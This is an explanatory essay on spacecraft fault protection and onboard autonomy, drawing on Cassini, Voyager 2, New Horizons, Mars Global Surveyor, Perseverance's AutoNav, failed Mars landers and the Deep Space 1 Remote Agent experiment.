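In November 2010, Cassini entered safe mode shortly before a flyby of Saturn's moon Titan. According to JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*, the craft would probably not be fully working again in time, but it had 53 more Titan flybys planned. If each flyby is worth the same, stopping would lose one flyby (S = 1) and losing the craft would lose all 54 (L = 54), so stopping made sense if carrying on had more than about a 2 per cent chance of losing the craft. This estimate is crude, but it explains why engineers accept some unnecessary stops. An idle spacecraft also harms no one, which may not be true of an AI copy that stops work to ask for instructions.

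Morgan lists every time that Cassini had entered safe mode by 2011:

| Date | What went wrong | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 1998 | A spare star sensor did not line up with the main one | Unforeseen; tests on Earth could not reproduce it |
| 11 January 1999 | A limit in the pointing software was too sensitive | A setting that only flight could show to be wrong |
| 10 May 2001 | The command sequence lacked a setting for the backup computer | Operator error |
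| 12 May 2003 | The command sequence lacked a pointing direction | Operator error |
| 11 September 2007 | A cosmic ray turned off the radio amplifier | Space environment |
| 2 November 2010 | A cosmic ray corrupted a command from Earth | Space environment |

None of the six events began with a part wearing out. The 2001 and 2003 events followed faulty instructions from the ground team, and the 1999 event came from a wrong number that engineers had put into the software. Six events on one craft are too few to establish a general rate, but they show that fault protection has to guard a spacecraft against its controllers' mistakes as well as hazards in space. Safe mode does this partly by discarding the current command sequence.

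### When no command arrives

Safe mode doesn't help if the craft can't hear Earth. A broken receiver looks the same on board as a ground team that isn't sending commands. Designers therefore add a command-loss timer, which restarts its countdown each time a command arrives. If the timer reaches zero, the software treats the silence as a failure on the craft and starts trying alternatives.

Cassini's timer was set to several days. If it ran out, the craft would enter safe mode and switch to another oscillator, the component that sets the radio's frequency. It would then wait 15 hours for a command. If none came, it would begin swapping its radio units for their spares, waiting five to seven hours after each step. These waits covered about two round trips for a radio signal, long enough for the ground team to try reaching the craft in its new state. After about five days and 20 hours, the craft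 would switch to its backup computer and go through the steps again. It would keep repeating this until a command got through, then keep the configuration that had worked.

The method needs no diagnosis because the craft keeps changing things until one change works. However, it may change things that were never broken. For example, an antenna failure on Earth can also stop commands from arriving, and the craft cannot distinguish this from a fault in its own receiver. So even when a team has nothing to change, it must send a command before the timer runs out.

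Voyager 2 had a different safeguard when it lost contact. On 21 July 2023, its controllers sent planned commands that unintentionally turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. At 19.9 billion km, the centre of the beam would have missed Earth by almost 700 million km, more than four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The craft could no longer receive ordinary commands, and its data no longer reached Earth.

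Nothing on board had broken, and Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna on Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, according to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023), so the controllers could expect to regain contact after 86 days if all else failed. Before then, several antennas working together picked up a faint carrier signal, which showed that the probe was still operating. The Deep Space Network's station at Canberra then sent a very strong command to turn the antenna back, although JPL had warned that this might not work. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the team waited 37 hours to learn the result. Full contact returned on 4 August, two weeks after the mistake.

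The scheduled reset was useful because it didn't depend on the craft detecting an error. Voyager 2 had followed its commands, so a monitor that only compared its actual orientation with the commanded one would have found no problem. A scheduled reset can re-aim the antenna without a diagnosis of why it is pointing the wrong way, but it requires a correct record of where Earth will be.

### When stopping would lose the mission

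A craft can't stop and wait for Earth while it is landing or entering orbit. If it doesn't fire its engine at the right time to enter orbit, it flies past the planet. In the comparison above, stopping during either event is as bad as losing the craft, so S equals L. Stopping is then worse than carrying on, unless carrying on is certain to fail.

JPL's rules make an exception for such periods. If an event is essential and Earth cannot intervene, fault protection should try to restore whatever the craft needs to finish the event on time. The craft must also be able to handle a computer restart during the event.

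Ground teams can prepare by turning individual monitors and responses on or off. Morgan gives several reasons to do this, including that a response may suit only one event or may conflict with the sequence that is running. JPL prefers to tie these changes to the craft's overall mode, because a team that sends a separate command for each change could forget one or send it at the wrong time, leaving the craft with a mixture of two sets of rules.

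New Horizons had both sets of rules for its flyby of Pluto on 14 July 2015. Ten days earlier, the ordinary rules still applied. The ground team was storing nine days of flyby commands on the spacecraft's main computer, which was also compressing earlier data and transmitting to Earth. According to *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015), the processor could not handle storing and compressing at the same time. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and stopped its observations.

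Earth lost contact with New Horizons at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time on 4 July and regained it at 3:15 p.m., according to Sky & Telescope (2015). Signals from the spacecraft took 4.5 hours to arrive, so it had stopped transmitting at about 9:24 a.m. Its backup computer was transmitting by about 10:45, roughly three hours before anyone on Earth knew that the link had failed.

NASA reported that the investigation found no hardware or software fault and traced the problem to a hard-to-detect timing flaw in the command sequence the spacecraft was following. The mission's leaders gave up the remaining early observations to concentrate on the recovery, and science resumed on 7 July. New Horizons lost 30 of the 496 observations planned between 4 July and the end of the close approach, but the mission needed none of those 30 for its main goals.

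The same safe mode would have been disastrous during the flyby, because the full recovery took three days and Pluto would not have stayed in view that long. For the flyby, the team put the craft into encounter mode. If the computer failed in this mode, it would restart and rejoin the timetable in about seven minutes. A restart could not recover pictures missed in the meantime, so the planners also scheduled repeats of the most important observations, spaced so that one restart could not ruin both attempts.

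Cassini's arrival at Saturn in July 2004 required more changes. The main engine had to slow the craft enough for Saturn's gravity to capture it, and there would be no second attempt. Before launch, engineers had planned to pressurise and check the fuel tanks 30 days before the burn, then turn off the responses to excess pressure while the engine fired. They had judged that excess pressure would be extremely improbable by then, and a false alarm could have interfered with the burn.

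One month after launch, however, the helium regulator leaked at 1,700 cubic centimetres per minute, probably because a particle had lodged in it. The worst rate in testing had been 1.70. The tanks could not stay pressurised for 30 days with a leak this large, so the team decided to open the helium valve only 70 seconds before the burn and close it when the tanks reached the right pressure.

The new plan could fail in new ways, and the team prepared a response to each. If the helium valve stuck closed, the craft would switch to a second valve. If the regulator failed, it would switch to the backup. These responses would have kept the engine supplied, whereas safe mode would have ended the attempt. The burn went perfectly, so the automatic swaps were never tested in a real failure.

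Morgan thinks engineers were wrong to accept the regulator's risk before launch without adequate test data. They could correct the mistake because the leak appeared more than six years before the burn and the software had room for new responses. If a fault had first appeared during the burn, the craft would have had only the responses already on board.

### When the safe state is not safe

Two missions to Mars ended after faulty commands from Earth. The Soviet Union launched Phobos 1 in July 1988 to study Mars and its moon Phobos. By the usual account, controllers sent a faulty command at the end of August that turned off the system that controlled the craft's orientation. Its solar panels turned away from the Sun, and its batteries ran down. The controllers discovered the loss when the craft did not answer at a scheduled contact on 2 September. The gap between contacts did far more harm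 than the light delay, which was minutes at most.

The loss of Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter, is more troubling because the craft did have a safe state and entered it. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) gives the likely causes identified by an internal review board. In September 2005, the ground team updated the angle at which the antenna should point in an emergency, entering it with slightly different precision in each of the craft's two redundant control systems. The mismatch was harmless, but engineers later noticed it and, in June 2006, sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses.

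The mistake removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and also corrupted the emergency angle for the antenna. It did no visible damage for five months. Then, on 2 November 2006, a routine command to move the panels drove one of them against its mechanical stop. From there, each automatic response made sense given what the software could measure, but together they probably destroyed the craft:

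| Actual condition | Onboard diagnosis | What the craft did |
|---|---|---|
| A solar panel had reached its mechanical stop | The panel's drive was stuck | It switched to the backup drive controller and turned to its emergency orientation |
| Sunlight was overheating a battery in this orientation | The battery was overcharged | It cut short the battery's charging on every orbit |
| The emergency antenna angle was wrong | None | It pointed the antenna away from Earth |

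The remaining battery couldn't charge enough to run the whole spacecraft. Both batteries were probably drained within 12 hours, or within 11 according to JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*.

The ground team had one chance to see the problem, a 13-minute contact on 2 November. The craft reported many alarms, but its data suggested that the backup drive was working and that there was no immediate danger. At the next contact, about two hours later, the main receivers detected no signal. The team declared an emergency on 4 November, when the batteries were probably already flat. NASA ended the search in January 2007.

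Light delay alone doesn't explain the loss. Even with Mars at its farthest, ten hours would have allowed at least 13 round-trip signals, so Earth in principle had time to turn the craft away from the Sun. But the misdirected antenna kept Earth from detecting the overheating or correcting it, so only the craft could have solved the problem. Its software had no instruction to check whether the emergency orientation was safe for the batteries.

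The designers share responsibility with the operator who made the error. The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the mistake. It also found that the fault protection could not handle the faults the craft had probably met. Staff and budget cuts may have added to the risk, but the board found no direct evidence that they caused the loss. No one heard from the craft again, so this account is a reconstruction, supported by the faulty upload and the last alarms.

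Voyager 2 also lost its link after a command from Earth, but its power came from radioactive material and didn't depend on which way it faced. Its scheduled reset could still point the antenna correctly. On Mars Global Surveyor, the emergency orientation threatened the power supply, and the number that should have preserved the link was corrupt. Errors in emergency settings are especially easy to miss because normal operations may never use those settings.

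The board addressed both sources of the failure. It told other missions to review non-routine changes to stored data more thoroughly before sending them, and to check whether their emergency modes could cause overheating. Such checks might have saved Mars Global Surveyor, but they are hard to make complete because a safe state has to remain safe after any fault that triggers it, including one the designers never considered.

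## How does a craft steer itself when Earth's answer would come too late?

A craft in safe mode can stop and wait for Earth, but it isn't practical for a rover to do so at every rock on a drive. At its top speed of 4.2 centimetres per second, Perseverance covers a metre in about 24 seconds, much less time than a reply from Earth would take, so it relies on its AutoNav software to choose the path between waypoints. A craft landing on Mars or touching an asteroid depends even more on its own software, because the event can be over before the signal that it has begun reaches Earth.

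### How AutoNav chooses the next metre

AutoNav repeats its cycle about once a metre. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes the version JPL was testing in simulation shortly before Perseverance landed.

Two cameras on the rover's mast photograph the ground ahead from slightly different positions. Nearby objects shift more between the two pictures than distant ones do, and the software uses these shifts to calculate where points on the ground lie. It sorts the points into a grid and gives each square the average height of the points inside it. It then uses this height map to work out how steep and rough the ground is, and gives each area a penalty. The penalty is infinite for ground that is too steep or that people have placed off limits. Ground the cameras have not yet seen gets a higher penalty than ground known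 to be flat, so the rover can enter it but takes a good alternative if there is one.

Next, the software draws up candidate paths. Perseverance can't steer its wheels while it is moving, so each path is a turn on the spot followed by two arcs of fixed curvature. With 14 possible turns (one of which is no turn at all), 11 choices for the first three-metre arc and 11 for the second, there are 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, each about six metres long. The software ranks them by a weighted sum:

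path cost = steering time + terrain cost along the path + estimated cost from the path's end to the goal

The last term stops the rover from choosing six easy metres that lead away from where it is going.

The path that scores best on the cost map may still be unsafe, because the map doesn't show how the rover would sit on the ground. So the software checks the paths from best score to worst, placing an imaginary rover at intervals along each one. It finds the highest and lowest ground each wheel could be resting on, then uses these heights to calculate the worst possible tilt, suspension angles and clearance under the body. If any of them breaks a limit, it rejects the path. Once it has found enough acceptable paths, it picks the one with the best score.

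The rover then drives only the first metre of the chosen path, or makes only the first 30 degrees of a turn, before it takes new pictures and plans again. It plans the other five metres mainly to check that the first one doesn't lead into a dead end.

The clearance check is the slow part. Each calculation takes an estimated 10 to 20 milliseconds on the rover's computer, and a six-metre path needs 24 of them, one every 25 centimetres. Checking all 1,694 paths would take more than three minutes. Abcouwer and colleagues treat 275 calculations, which take about three to four seconds, as the most the rover can do without stopping to wait. That is enough for 11 to 21 whole paths, depending on how much the paths overlap. If the software ranks the paths poorly, it may reject one after another while the rover stands still. Engineers call this overthinking, and in the simulations it happened in 20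 per cent of planning cycles on difficult ground.

Abcouwer and colleagues tried to improve the ranking with a machine-learning model that predicts which ground will fail the check. They let the model reorder the list but kept the original check for every path. A wrong prediction could waste time or lengthen the route but couldn't by itself get an unsafe path approved.

The check is cautious because it assumes the worst position each wheel could be in. It is still less restrictive than the older method, which enlarged every obstacle to allow for the rover's full size, because the rover can now straddle a rock that fits underneath it. In simulations reported in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018), the older method found a way through only 40 per cent of the time when rocks covered a tenth of the ground. When rocks covered a fifth, detours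 under the new check added 33 per cent to the distance, compared with 3 per cent for an ideal planner that knew exactly how the rover would sit.

### What people still decide

AutoNav measures only the shape of the ground. It cannot distinguish firm soil from a sand trap of the same shape, and it does not account for the value of a sample tube. People therefore set keep-out zones before a drive, along with waypoints and limits. Their biggest decision is where to use AutoNav at all.

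*Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes two possible routes to an ancient river delta, which the team wanted the rover to reach quickly in March 2022. The direct route was 2.4 km long but crossed a region of sand ripples and rocky outcrops, where the planners expected many drives of less than 50 metres. A route around it was 4.8 km long, but AutoNav had already handled similar ground and could cover 200 to 250 metres a sol. At those rates the long route would take 19 to 24 sols of driving, while the short one would take 48 at 50 metres a sol.

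The team took the long route. Perseverance covered 5,063 metres in 31 sols, more than it had driven in the previous 13 months, and AutoNav planned 94.8 per cent of the distance. That share was high partly because the team kept the rover on ground that suited the software.

The ground team also found a way to keep the rover driving through restricted sols, when they have to plan before the latest data arrive. The rover stored the number of the route leg it was on and kept it when the computer shut down for the night. The team could then send the old route again with more waypoints at the end, and the rover would resume from the right leg. On sols 407 to 409 it drove 699.9 metres this way. The drivers had to write each extension without knowing where the previous sol's drive had ended, so the plan had to work from anywhere on the route, or even well off it. They could do this because AutoNav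 would get the rover past whatever rocks lay nearby.

The campaign's worst interruption came from a software bug unrelated to steering. On sol 390, the bug restarted the computer in the middle of a drive and put the rover into safe mode. The team lost two planned drives and spent the next two sols on recovery and new pictures.

### The driving record

*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) covers the rover's first Martian year. Perseverance drove 17.7 km in that time, and AutoNav evaluated 88 per cent of that distance, or about 15.6 km. The previous record was 2.4 km, which Opportunity accumulated over 14 years. Perseverance also set distance records of 699.9 metres without human review and 347.7 metres in one day.

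Perseverance has since beaten the one-day figure. It drove 411.7 metres in about 4 hours 24 minutes on 19 June 2025, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). On 11 October 2026, it became the vehicle that had driven farthest on another world, NASA (2026) announced. It had then driven 45.22 km, compared with Opportunity's 45.16 km, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026).

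How much of that distance did the rover steer itself? The usual answer is 90 per cent. The Tribune's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* attributes to the project manager, Steven Lee, the statement that 90 per cent of drives happen autonomously, with no human intervention. But Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, break down the distance to 11 December 2025 by driving mode, and the result is lower:

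| Mode | What the rover does at an obstacle | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around it | 31,857 m | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Stops | 257 m | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Keeps to the path sent from Earth | 9,911 m | 23.4% |

Maimone and colleagues also use the 90 per cent figure in their text. *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as distance that the self-driving system executed or evaluated. The word "evaluated" probably explains why this figure is higher than three quarters, since it would include stretches where the software analysed the ground while the rover followed a path that people had drawn. Three quarters is the better figure for steering in the ordinary sense.

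Part of the gap between Perseverance and Opportunity also reflects faster hardware and a steadier power supply, so better decision-making software doesn't explain all of it. Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity typically had to stand still for about two minutes at each step while their computers analysed the pictures. Driving with AutoNav could be four to ten times slower than following a path planned by humans, so their teams used it for less than 7 per cent of the distance. Perseverance has a second computer with a dedicated image-processing chip and can usually plan while it drives. It also runs on nuclear power, whereas Opportunity depended on sunlight.

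There is some evidence that the software also works on difficult ground. Perseverance crossed Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometre wide, in roughly a third of the time earlier NASA rovers would have needed, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*. The comparison is an estimate, because no earlier rover made the same crossing.

### Keeping track of position

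AutoNav can detect a rock, but a keep-out zone is marked only on a map, so the rover has to determine its position on that map to stay outside the zone.

Perseverance uses visual odometry to measure how far it has moved, because its wheels slip and counting their turns is not enough. Software picks out features of the ground in one picture, finds them again in the next, and calculates how far the rover moved between the two. On a sandy slope called Midtoya, the wheels slipped by more than 94 per cent, so a metre of wheel rotation moved the rover less than six centimetres.

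Visual odometry works 99.83 per cent of the time, according to Maimone and colleagues, but it needs visible features on the ground. In late 2024 the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that visual odometry failed 34 times, 42 per cent of all its failures up to December 2025. Fault protection ended the first two drives there. For the third, the drivers switched off the usual response and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew from the design specifications that the rover could free itself even if its wheels turned that far without moving it forward, and the earlier drives had shown that the ground was firm. AutoNav could not have made that exception, because the decision depended on engineering documents as well as pictures of the ground.

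Even when visual odometry works, small errors add up. On a long drive the estimated position can be wrong by as much as 35 metres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). AutoNav allows for the growing error by keeping farther away from the keep-out zones. If the position could be wrong by a distance u in any direction, and the rover's width is b, then a corridor between two zones is usable only if its width w satisfies

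w > 2u + b

Perseverance is about 3 metres wide. It would need a corridor more than 73 metres wide if its position were uncertain by 35 metres, but only 5 metres wide if the uncertainty were one metre.

This stopped the rover on sol 385, during the drive to the delta. Its route led between two craters, and the drivers had marked both rims as keep-out zones to keep it from going over the edge. The rover had driven 470 metres under the same plan, and the uncertainty in its position had grown until the enlarged zones closed the gap between the craters. AutoNav found no permitted path and stopped the rover after 14 metres that sol. The team had expected this, and they compared new pictures with the orbital map, reset its position estimate and sent it through.

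A person on Earth had to do this matching until February 2026, when Perseverance began using software called Mars Global Localization. The rover takes a panorama, converts it into a view from above, and slides that view across a stored orbital map to find the best match. Nash and colleagues tested the method on 264 earlier panoramas. It was accurate to 0.36 metres overall, and 99 per cent of its answers were within 0.93 metres of human specialists' answers. JPL's announcement gives an accuracy of about 25 centimetres, which is the most common error rather than the largest.

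A wrong position could be worse than an uncertain one, because AutoNav would treat it as accurate and drive close to hazards. Errors are possible because the calculation runs on a fast commercial processor that has no special protection against radiation and that Perseverance originally used to talk to its helicopter. The engineers therefore gave the software authority in stages. In early tests on Mars, the rover calculated its position but did not use the result. In January 2025, two runs on the same data differed by one millimetre, and the comparison step rejected them. The engineers traced the difference to faulty memory cells, wrote software to avoid those cells, and relaxed the rule to allow differences of up to about 10 centimetres.

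On 2 February 2026, one attempt failed a file check, the next two gave identical answers, and the rover adopted the new position. The software also rejects any answer that would move the rover's estimated position too far at once.

Perseverance can match its surroundings only to a map it carries, and the map the team sent in December 2025 covered about one square kilometre. JPL's claim that the rover can now drive potentially unlimited distances without contacting Earth is therefore an overstatement for now. As of 16 February 2026, the longest drive without human review was still a 699.9-metre drive in 2022.

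### Finding a safe place to touch down

A lander has to find its position while falling. When Perseverance reached Mars on 18 February 2021, its signals took more than 11 minutes to reach Earth, and the descent took about seven. By the time the ground team heard that the craft had entered the atmosphere, it had been on the surface for about four minutes.

Perseverance's landing target in Jezero Crater was near cliffs, boulders and sand, and the craft's own estimate of its position could have been wrong by about three kilometres. It therefore used terrain-relative navigation. While the craft hung from its parachute, a camera photographed the ground, and software matched landmarks in the pictures to a stored map made from orbit, which was meant to reduce the error to about 40 metres. The software then used a second map, on which people had rated the danger of each area, to choose the safest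 spot the craft could still reach. The rocket stage flew there and lowered the rover.

The software had narrow authority. People had decided years earlier what counted as dangerous, and the software only had to work out which parts of their map were within reach. It landed the rover safely but a few kilometres from the delta, on the far side of the sand ripples, so the rover later needed the five-kilometre drive.

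NASA's OSIRIS-REx used a similar method to collect a sample from the asteroid Bennu on 20 October 2020, when a signal took about 18.5 minutes to travel one way. The engineers had planned to guide the descent with a laser that measured the distance to the surface, because they expected Bennu to have broad areas of fine material. When the craft arrived in December 2018, they found boulders almost everywhere. The design had assumed a safe area about 50 metres across, but the one at the chosen site was only about 16 metres across.

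The team switched to natural feature tracking, which compares pictures from the descent with a catalogue of landmarks. The team built the catalogue and a map of hazards from pictures the craft had taken during months close to Bennu. During the descent, the software predicted where the craft would touch the surface. If that point was hazardous, the craft would fire its thrusters and back away at a height of about 5 metres. At its descent speed of about 10 centimetres per second, it would be about 50 seconds from the surface at that height, and an answer from Earth would have taken 37 minutes.

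OSIRIS-REx touched Bennu within a metre of its target and never needed to retreat, so the mission tested its guidance but not its escape. Letting the craft decide whether to escape was still sensible. A false alarm would have wasted one attempt, and the craft carried enough nitrogen, the gas it used to stir up the sample, for three.

### Two landings that failed

Mars Polar Lander, a NASA craft, disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. It was not transmitting at the time, so JPL's review board had to reconstruct what happened from the design and tests. In its 2000 report, the board identified an early engine shutdown as the most probable cause.

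The lander had a sensor on each leg to detect the ground. The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could produce a false touchdown signal. The software was supposed to ignore anything the sensors reported that early. It did not act on the signal, but it kept it in memory. At about 40 metres, the software began to check for touchdown, and it would have found the stored signal and shut off the engines at once. The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second. With Martian gravity at 3.7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the ground at

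√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

instead of the planned 2.4.

It made sense to let the lander decide when to shut off its engines, because the last 40 metres take only seconds, but the programmers did not properly allow for false signals from the legs. The engineers knew the legs could produce these signals, but the software requirements did not describe them. A test of the legs might have revealed the problem, but the sensors had been wired incorrectly, and the team did not repeat the full test after correcting the wiring.

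The terms of the delegation were arguably also to blame. The software could take an irreversible step based on one stored signal, even though it had started checking for touchdown because the radar showed the lander was about 40 metres up. Requiring the signal and the radar to agree might have saved the craft. But the board had no data from the descent, so it could not rule out other causes.

The evidence is much better for Schiaparelli, a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) lost on 19 October 2016, because the craft transmitted during its descent. ESA's inquiry, which reported in 2017, found that when the parachute opened, the craft swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor's output stayed at its maximum for longer than the designers had expected. The software treated this output as real rotation and calculated that the craft had tipped about 165 degrees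 from upright, so that it was almost upside down.

The error did no harm until the radar began measuring the distance to the ground. The radar beam can point at an angle, so the software multiplied the measured distance r by the cosine of the tilt θ to get the height:

h = r cos θ

The cosine of 165 degrees is negative (−0.97), so the software calculated that Schiaparelli was below the surface of Mars. It released the parachute, fired the thrusters for three seconds instead of about 30, and switched to its post-landing routine. Schiaparelli was still about 3.7 km up, and it hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

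A person watching live would have seen that a negative height was impossible, but no one could watch live, so the software needed to check for it, and the designers had not included that check. The inquiry criticised this omission, the handling of the sensor's limit and the computer models of the parachute, which had predicted much gentler swinging. Its recommendations included a check that the calculated height is not negative. As with Mars Polar Lander, the craft had to make the decision itself, and the main fault was in the designers' assumptions before launch.

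The OSIRIS-REx team also made a wrong assumption before launch, about the surface of Bennu. But the spacecraft had almost two years at the asteroid before it had to touch the ground, and the team used that time to change its navigation method. Schiaparelli first encountered its parachute's real behaviour a few minutes before landing, when no one on Earth could do anything about it.

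## Can a spacecraft be given goals instead of commands?

AutoNav chooses the path between waypoints, but people still plan the rest of the rover's sol. Goal-based commanding delegates more. The team tells the craft what to achieve, and onboard software works out the steps. NASA tested this in deep space in May 1999, when a program called Remote Agent ran the main activities of the test craft Deep Space 1 for a total of 35 hours.

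Goals are attractive under a long signal delay because they can still apply when circumstances change. The mission team writes a command sequence for the conditions it expects, so if something breaks, the remaining commands may no longer make sense and the craft usually has to stop. A goal such as photographing an asteroid still makes sense, provided the software can find another way to do it. The drawback is that the team can't predict exactly what the craft will do or when.

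### From a goal to a command

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes a program with four parts. A mission manager stored the goals and selected those for the next few days. A planner turned them into a schedule, and an executive carried it out by sending commands to the craft's ordinary flight software. A diagnosis program called Livingstone checked whether the sensor readings matched what those commands should have produced.

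Engineers gave Remote Agent models that described the craft's parts and the rules for using them. On a conventional mission, people write a sequence of commands and then check it against the flight rules. Remote Agent's planner applied the rules as it built the schedule. One rule prevented the craft from taking pictures while its ion engine was running. Another reserved 2,416 watts for the engine whenever it ran.

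One of the goals in the 1999 test was to spend an hour a day working out the craft's position. The mission manager passed this goal to the planner, along with the craft's expected state. According to the model, a position fix required pictures of suitable asteroids, so the planner requested a list of them from the navigation software. It then added a task to photograph each one.

The camera had to point at an asteroid the whole time it was photographing it. If the craft would be facing elsewhere, the planner added a turn, using an estimate of how long the turn would take from the software that controlled the craft's orientation. It also scheduled picture-taking and engine firing at different times, and checked that total power use never exceeded what the solar panels could supply. If there wasn't time for every asteroid, it could drop the less important ones.

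The executive then broke each task into commands. For the pictures, it commanded a series of snapshots and checked that the camera stayed on. The schedule gave time ranges instead of fixed times, so the pictures could start later if a turn was slow. Curiosity's master sequence, by contrast, started each block of work at a set time.

The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a schedule of 15 to 25 activities on the craft's 20-megahertz processor. It built the schedule one piece at a time and, when two pieces conflicted, went back and tried a different choice. Bernard and colleagues acknowledge that it was unsuitable for situations that needed an answer within seconds or a few minutes. The executive and Livingstone had to handle those situations without a new plan.

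### A camera that would not switch off

The team tested Remote Agent's response to faults by feeding it false sensor readings. In the first simulated fault, the camera's power switch was stuck on.

When the executive sent the command to switch the camera off, Livingstone used its model to predict that the switch sensor would read "off" and the current would stop. The readings showed that the camera was still on. Livingstone then looked for a combination of working and failed parts that could explain them. Its model gave a switch seven possible conditions, including on, off, stuck on and unknown, and allowed for faulty sensors too.

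It chose the most likely combination that was consistent with the readings. Suppose every part has the same small probability p of failing, independently of the others. A stuck switch explains both readings with one failure, which has probability p. If the switch worked, both sensors must have failed, which has probability p². If p is one in 1,000, the stuck switch is a thousand times more likely. The same method can identify a faulty sensor instead, if that is the most likely explanation of the readings.

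Livingstone also recommended repairs, starting with the least demanding action that might work, which here was sending the command again. After several failed attempts, it classed the switch as permanently stuck, and the executive abandoned the plan because later tasks might have depended on the camera being off. The executive put the craft into standby and gave the planner an updated description of the craft's condition. The planner then produced a schedule that left the camera on and allowed for the extra power it would use, and the craft resumed work.

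Conventional fault protection would normally have put the craft into safe mode at this point. Remote Agent's designers wanted a craft to keep working through faults in ordinary operations as well as during events such as Cassini's arrival at Saturn, for which engineers prepare responses in advance. To make that practical, they had the software work out the responses itself.

The simulated fault also prevented Remote Agent from turning the camera off. Two months before the test, the mission's managers had asked the team to leave the camera on because they were worried about temperature changes, so the team kept the false reading in place for the whole two-day test.

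### Testing plans that nobody has written

A ground team can rehearse a conventional command sequence before sending it. Remote Agent could produce far too many different schedules for the team to rehearse them all, and the most realistic test equipment ran no faster than the spacecraft. The team managed only ten tests in four weeks on one such machine.

They therefore did most of their testing on simpler simulators that could skip idle periods. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that they tested the planner on about 200 variations of its goals and starting conditions, and Livingstone on hundreds of likely hardware failures. The team found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months. Bernard and colleagues count only 580 formal problem reports over two years, but the developers also fixed many bugs without reporting them.

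The planner was particularly hard to test. The team chose its test cases so that every pair of settings appeared together at least once, but one problem depended on three settings: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next picture session began and how long the craft took to turn. If each had ten possible values, there would be 1,000 combinations, and as few as 100 tests could cover every pair while missing the other 900.

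The testers had also assumed that turns would take at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour. Then, in March 1999, the mission's managers limited the engine to about 12 hours of firing, and the team replaced its six-day test with a two-day one that had less spare time between activities. Sometimes the planner worked as designed but kept revisiting its choices until it ran out of time.

A fault could force the planner to start again at any moment, so the team had to consider all 172,800 seconds of the two-day test. They identified 25 moments at which the form of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. The tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would find no plan at about 0.5 per cent of possible start times, or a little over 14 minutes in total. The team prepared procedures in case a fault occurred at one of those times.

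By then, the team no longer fixed every bug it found, because any change to the code could introduce a new error and there was little time to repeat the tests. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. The team left the code alone where it could and arranged the test to avoid the bug.

The mission also limited the harm that untested behaviour could do. A single command, from Earth or from the craft's own fault protection, could disable Remote Agent completely. All its messages to the rest of the craft passed through a small program in the ordinary flight software, which could block them and shut Remote Agent down. The onboard safeguards mattered because a command from Earth would have taken almost seven minutes to arrive.

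Remote Agent's fault limits were slightly tighter than those of the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection, which gave it the first chance to fix a problem. If Remote Agent took too long, the ordinary fault protection would shut it down and take over. Remote Agent could still send a harmful command or use too much memory or processor time before anything stopped it, so engineers reviewed the commands it issued in rehearsals and ran a test program that used up the computer's resources.

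### The engine that stayed on

Remote Agent took control at about 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May 1999. The team had planned a cautious 12-hour session first, with a schedule prepared on Earth, but Deep Space 1 had entered safe mode on 6 May and the recovery had used up a week. Mission managers agreed to go straight to the two-day test.

Within hours, the planner surprised the team by revisiting its choices much more often than it had in the previous day's rehearsal. They didn't know why, but it still produced a valid plan. The engineers later found that the craft's list of asteroids differed from the one on Earth, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. They counted the valid plan as evidence that the planner could cope with late changes. Bernard and colleagues also admit that their unease resembled the objections raised by opponents of autonomy.

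Remote Agent then dealt with the simulated camera fault, photographed the asteroids and started the ion engine. At around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not shut the engine down as planned.

The executive did several jobs at once by running separate threads, which are parts of a program that take turns on the processor. The processor can switch from one thread to another at almost any moment. Programmers can prevent a switch during a delicate step by marking it as a critical section, but they had missed one in the code that carried out the plan. In simplified form, this kind of error can stop two threads as follows:

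| Step | Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks for a message from B and finds none | Is still working |
| 2 | Loses its turn before it can start waiting | Sends the message |
| 3 | Starts waiting for the message, which it has already missed | Starts waiting for A's reply |
| 4 | Waits | Waits |

The two threads were deadlocked, each waiting for something only the other could provide, so the executive issued no more commands from the plan, including the one to stop the engine. The error depended on exactly when the processor switched threads. If B had sent its message slightly earlier or later, A would have received it.

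The error had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). That record did not rule out a rare bug, since one that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs still has about a 5 per cent chance of never appearing in 3,000. This figure also assumes that flight conditions match those on the ground, and the testers had not anticipated the conditions that led to the deadlock.

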